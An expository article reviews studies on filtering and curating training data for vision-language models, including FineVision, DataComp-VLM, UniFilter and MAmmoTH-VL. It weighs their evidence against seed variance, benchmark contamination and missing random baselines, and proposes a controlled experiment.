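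One run per training set is rarely enough. *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026), by the data-curation company DatologyAI, reports that with uncurated data, scores for a single capability, such as counting or reading charts, had a standard deviation of 2.47 points across random seeds. The difference between two single runs would then have a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. Averaging five runs per training set would reduce it to about 1.6. Even with five runs, the verifier's three-point lead over the plain random subset in the invented example would be borderline, and its one-point lead over the full set could easily be chance. Averages over many benchmarks usually vary less. Each run with a random subset should use a new random draw, so that the result doesn't depend on one unusual sample.

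The test images must not also appear in the training data. *FineVision* (Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues, 2025) compared four open training collections with 66 public benchmarks and found that 1% to 3% of the training images closely matched test images. Retraining without these images lowered average scores by 1.6 to 3.7 points, more than many filters add. A filter that favours clean, benchmark-like images could raise the share of leaked images and so appear to improve training. The image matching sometimes treated charts with the same template but different numbers as duplicates, so charts need a different check. For charts drawn from code, the developer can compare the underlying data.

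The tests should also cover skills and groups that the filter might neglect. Wiedmann and colleagues cite an earlier finding that keeping only English captions raised scores on Western-centred benchmarks but made models worse at understanding other cultures.

The judge that selected the data should not grade the trained model, because it is likely to miss the same errors in the model's answers that it missed in the data.

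In *MAmmoTH-VL*, Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) similarly used a single model, InternVL2-Llama3-76B, to rewrite existing training examples, filter the results, and then rate 1,000 original and 1,000 rewritten examples. The rewritten examples scored higher for both content and relevance, but they may have been better or the model may have preferred its own writing. Guo and colleagues avoided this problem when they tested their trained model by using public benchmarks. Using a different model as the judge is better, but the two models may share errors, so answers checked by people or computed from a chart's code are safer.

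### Where filtering did not help

FineVision combines more than 200 public datasets into 24.3 million samples containing 88.9 million turns, each a question and its answer. Two 32-billion-parameter models, one for text and one for images and text, rated every turn from 1 to 5 on four qualities.

| Rating | Text in the judge's prompt | What a 5 means |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting | Question and answer | Clean, well-structured text |
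| Relevance | Question and answer | A direct, complete and accurate answer |
| Visual dependency | Question only | The question requires specific visual details |
| Image–question correspondence | Question only | The image contains everything the question needs |

Wiedmann and colleagues then trained small multimodal models on the turns that scored above various thresholds. Filtering by one rating at a time generally did not improve the average benchmark score. Training on the full dataset also gave better results than training only on turns that passed the threshold on all four ratings.

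They don't mention a random subset of equal size. Without that comparison, a negative result could hide a benefit, because a filtered set of ten million samples might beat a random ten million and still lose to all 24 million. The experiment therefore shows that filtering by these ratings was not worthwhile, but it doesn't show that the ratings are no better than chance.

The ratings were also unlikely to identify wrong answers. The judge that rated relevance was given the answer but not the image, and the prompts for the two visual ratings leave out the answer. No rating compared the answer with the image, so the electricity chart with the answer "July" could get a 5 on all four. The text ratings also barely distinguished between turns, because 97% of turns scored 4 or 5 for formatting and more than 85% did for relevance.

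The two visual ratings, by contrast, tended to move in opposite directions. Captions and general questions about photographs often scored high on visual dependency but low on image–question correspondence, so a rule that requires high scores on both will discard many ordinary items. Mathematics scored lower on all four ratings, so strict thresholds would also change the mix of subjects. Wiedmann and colleagues conclude only that their own ratings, used with simple thresholds, are poor filters. They point to other studies that improved training by selecting for difficulty or for agreement between image and text.

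Farina, Udandarao and colleagues (2026) found in *DataComp-VLM* that the mix of data, not filtering, was the key to a good training set. They collected 160 datasets with six trillion tokens of captions, documents that combine text and images, plain text, and instruction data (requests paired with responses). They tested ways of filtering, mixing, formatting and sampling this data on models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, trained on 6.25 to 200 billion tokens. The advantage of mixtures with a lot of instruction data over those with a lot of captions grew as training got larger.

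Their best dataset brought an 8-billion-parameter model to 63.6% on a core set of 33 tasks, 5.4 points above FineVision. That gap is between two whole datasets, so it doesn't measure the effect of filtering. The finding is also about relative importance, so a filter could still help a little within a good mixture, especially if the developer adds unchecked generated data.

Ghosh (2026), in *Concept Aware Batch Sampling Improves Language Image Pretraining*, writes that most filters judge samples one at a time and so overlook which concepts the whole dataset contains. Filtering may therefore improve training less than expected. Most filters also permanently discard data that a developer with a different goal might need later.

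### Where filtering appeared to help

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data*, built a filter called UniFilter. They took real web images and had Claude 3 Sonnet write about 40,000 captions for them at four levels of quality:

- 0: the caption has nothing to do with the image;
- 1: it describes the image with obvious errors;
- 2: it gets exactly one property wrong;
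- 3: it is detailed and correct.

They made a similar set of documents with several images each. They then trained a small multimodal model, built on a language model with half a billion parameters, to predict the level. It reached 94.8% accuracy on held-out synthetic examples from the same generator as the training examples, so accuracy on real captions may be lower. UniFilter scores 130 samples per second, about as fast as CLIPScore, so scoring 128 million pairs takes about 11 days.

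To test the filter, Wang and colleagues started from a pool of 128 million web images with captions. Each of six filters kept its top 30%, about 6 billion tokens, and they trained a separate model on 5 billion tokens from each selection. The table gives accuracy in percent on five sets of questions about images, and separately on TextVQA, the set that requires reading text in the image. MLM-Filter is an earlier multimodal model that scores captions on four criteria, and the Data Filtering Network is the CLIP-based filter by Fang and colleagues.

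| Filter | Average of five tests | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|
| UniFilter | 31.3 | 32.5 |
| MLM-Filter, caption text quality | 30.4 | 35.2 |
| MLM-Filter, image–text matching | 30.2 | 31.6 |
| MLM-Filter, object details | 29.4 | 31.6 |
| Data Filtering Network | 28.7 | 30.7 |
| MLM-Filter, semantic understanding | 27.4 | 29.8 |

UniFilter has the best average, 0.9 points ahead of the next filter. Wang and colleagues state that it beats both earlier methods on all five tests, but on TextVQA it is 2.7 points behind filtering by MLM-Filter's caption text quality score. The comparison keeps the pool, selection size and training the same for every filter, so it supports choosing UniFilter over the others. But it includes neither a random 30% of the pool nor the unfiltered pool, so it can't show how much any filter improves on random selection. The results also don't include a measure of variation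 between runs.

The advantage seems to last through instruction tuning. Wang and colleagues report that, after this stage, models pre-trained on UniFilter's selections still scored an average of 3.1 points higher on questions about images and 1.5 points higher on MMMU.

MAmmoTH-VL is closer to filtering synthetic data because its filter checks newly written text. Guo and colleagues sorted 153 public datasets by hand into 58 to keep, 60 to rewrite and 35 to drop. Models then expanded short answers with step-by-step explanations. InternVL2-Llama3-76B did the rewriting that involved images, then checked whether each question and answer made sense given the image. Guo and colleagues assume that this model verifies better than it generates. The finished dataset has 12 million examples.

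The filter's effect varied greatly with the type of data.

| Type of data | Share removed |
|---|---|
| General questions | 8.2% |
| Mathematics | 12.3% |
| Captions | 18.3% |
| Charts | 48.4% |
| Reading text in images | 54.9% |

To check the filter, Guo and colleagues had three people and the model label 60 items as good or bad. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa averaged 0.55 among the people and 0.64 between the model and the people. Sixty items are too few to show that the model was more consistent than the people, and far too few to estimate its error rate on charts.

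An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the dataset beat earlier open models by 8.1% on MathVerse, 7% on MMMU-Pro and 13.3% on MuirBench, which tests reasoning about several images. Those models were trained on other data, not on a random subset of equal size, so the comparisons measure the combined effect of the sources, the rewriting and the filter. *20/20 Vision Language Models* counts MAmmoTH-VL among the datasets released without an uncurated baseline trained with the same compute.

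Guo and colleagues also report an experiment in which filtering clearly improved the trained model. This filter removes more than half of one type of data and less than a tenth of another, so attributing such a gain to the judge's choices requires a comparison set that matches the filtered data in size and mix.

DatologyAI trained one model on MAmmoTH-VL's ten million single-image examples and another on a curated version of them, with the same architecture, training recipe and number of training tokens (25 billion). With 2-billion-parameter models, curation raised the average on 20 benchmarks by 11.7 points. The original examples had already passed a model judge, so data filtered this way can evidently still be improved a lot.

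But the curation combined filtering with removing duplicates, changing the mix and adding new synthetic data, so the 11.7-point gain can't be credited to the filter. Much of the gain came from tests of locating objects in images. On the 11 benchmarks that had influenced the pipeline's design, the gain was 15.4 points with these tests included and 4.8 without them. On the other nine, it was 7.2 points. DatologyAI also has a commercial interest in the result.

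### Why the results differ

The quality of the data before filtering is one possible cause. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of good items and 30% of bad ones. If 5% of a batch of 1,000 items are bad, it removes 35 bad items and 95 good ones, and the share of good items rises only from 95% to 98%. If half of the items are bad, it removes 350 bad items and 50 good ones, and the share rises from 50% to 75%. A filter that is worthwhile for raw data may therefore be wasteful for clean data.

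The results fit this pattern. UniFilter filtered noisy web data, while FineVision and DataComp-VLM started from existing datasets. In text-only training, *DataComp-LM* (2024) found that filtering web text with a model was a key part of building a good training set. This explanation is still a conjecture, because none of these studies applied the same filter to pools of different quality and compared the benefits.

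What the score measures could also matter. UniFilter learned to recognise captions with a single wrong property, while FineVision's ratings never compared the answer with the image. The experiment by Wang and colleagues provides a limited test of whether filtering for correctness works better than filtering for style. It used each of MLM-Filter's four criteria to select the same amount of data from the same pool for the same learner. The criterion clearly seemed to matter, since the averages ranged from 27.4 to 30.4. But caption text quality did slightly better than image–text matching, which doesn't support the idea that correctness matters most. For web captions, badly written text may be as large a problem as mismatches. No one has tested whether this is also true of generated answers about charts.

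*Filter Like You Test* (2025) scores data by how useful it is for training. Its scoring model learns from training examples for the tasks the final model should perform. The resulting filter reached 40.1% on ImageNet with a standard pool of web data, two points above earlier results. This is good evidence that usefulness can be a better criterion than apparent quality, at least for CLIP-type models. A developer who uses such a filter should also test the final model on unrelated tasks, because the filter may just be selecting data that resembles the tasks it learned from.

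Among the possible causes, data loss has the best experimental support. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* tested it directly on web data and found that the best degree of filtering depends on how long the model trains. In the UniFilter experiment, each model trained on 5 billion of about 6 billion available tokens, so none had to repeat data. FineVision's standard training run already covers the full dataset more than once. If the filtered runs used the same number of steps, a model trained on a fifth of the data would repeat each item five times as often. That could explain why the full dataset performed better, but FineVision's experiment can't confirm it without a random subset of equal size for comparison. Repairing faulty items instead of dropping them, as VERITAS does, would preserve more of the data.

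Newly generated data may benefit more from filtering because nobody has checked it yet. Guo and colleagues inspected their rewritten examples by hand and found invented details, especially in charts and images of text, the two types from which their filter later removed the most. FineVision also contains synthetic data, but much of it comes from published datasets whose creators had often filtered it already. Several of its parts have "filtered" in their names. This explanation is also conjecture, and it overlaps with the first, since new data may benefit only because it contains more errors.

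Filters also change the mix of training data, which Farina and colleagues found to matter more than filtering. If a pool contained equal numbers of general questions and questions about text in images, MAmmoTH-VL's filter would leave twice as many general questions. This could hurt a model's reading ability even if every removal was correct. A strict threshold similarly changes the mix by discarding difficult items. Farina and colleagues tested the effect of mixing, but it is still conjecture that changes in the mix explain why particular filters succeed or fail.

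One experiment could separate several of these causes. A developer would start with a newly generated pool and a cleaned version of it, cut to the same size and with the same mix of types. One judge would select examples from each pool for correctness and another would select for style, keeping equal numbers of each type, and a matched random subset of each pool would serve as the control. These six subsets and the two full pools make eight training sets, or 40 runs with five seeds each. FineVision's standard run took about 20 hours on 32 H100 processors, so 40 such runs would need about 25,600 processor-hours. A smaller learner or shorter training would need less compute, but the developer would then have to repeat the most important comparisons at full scale.
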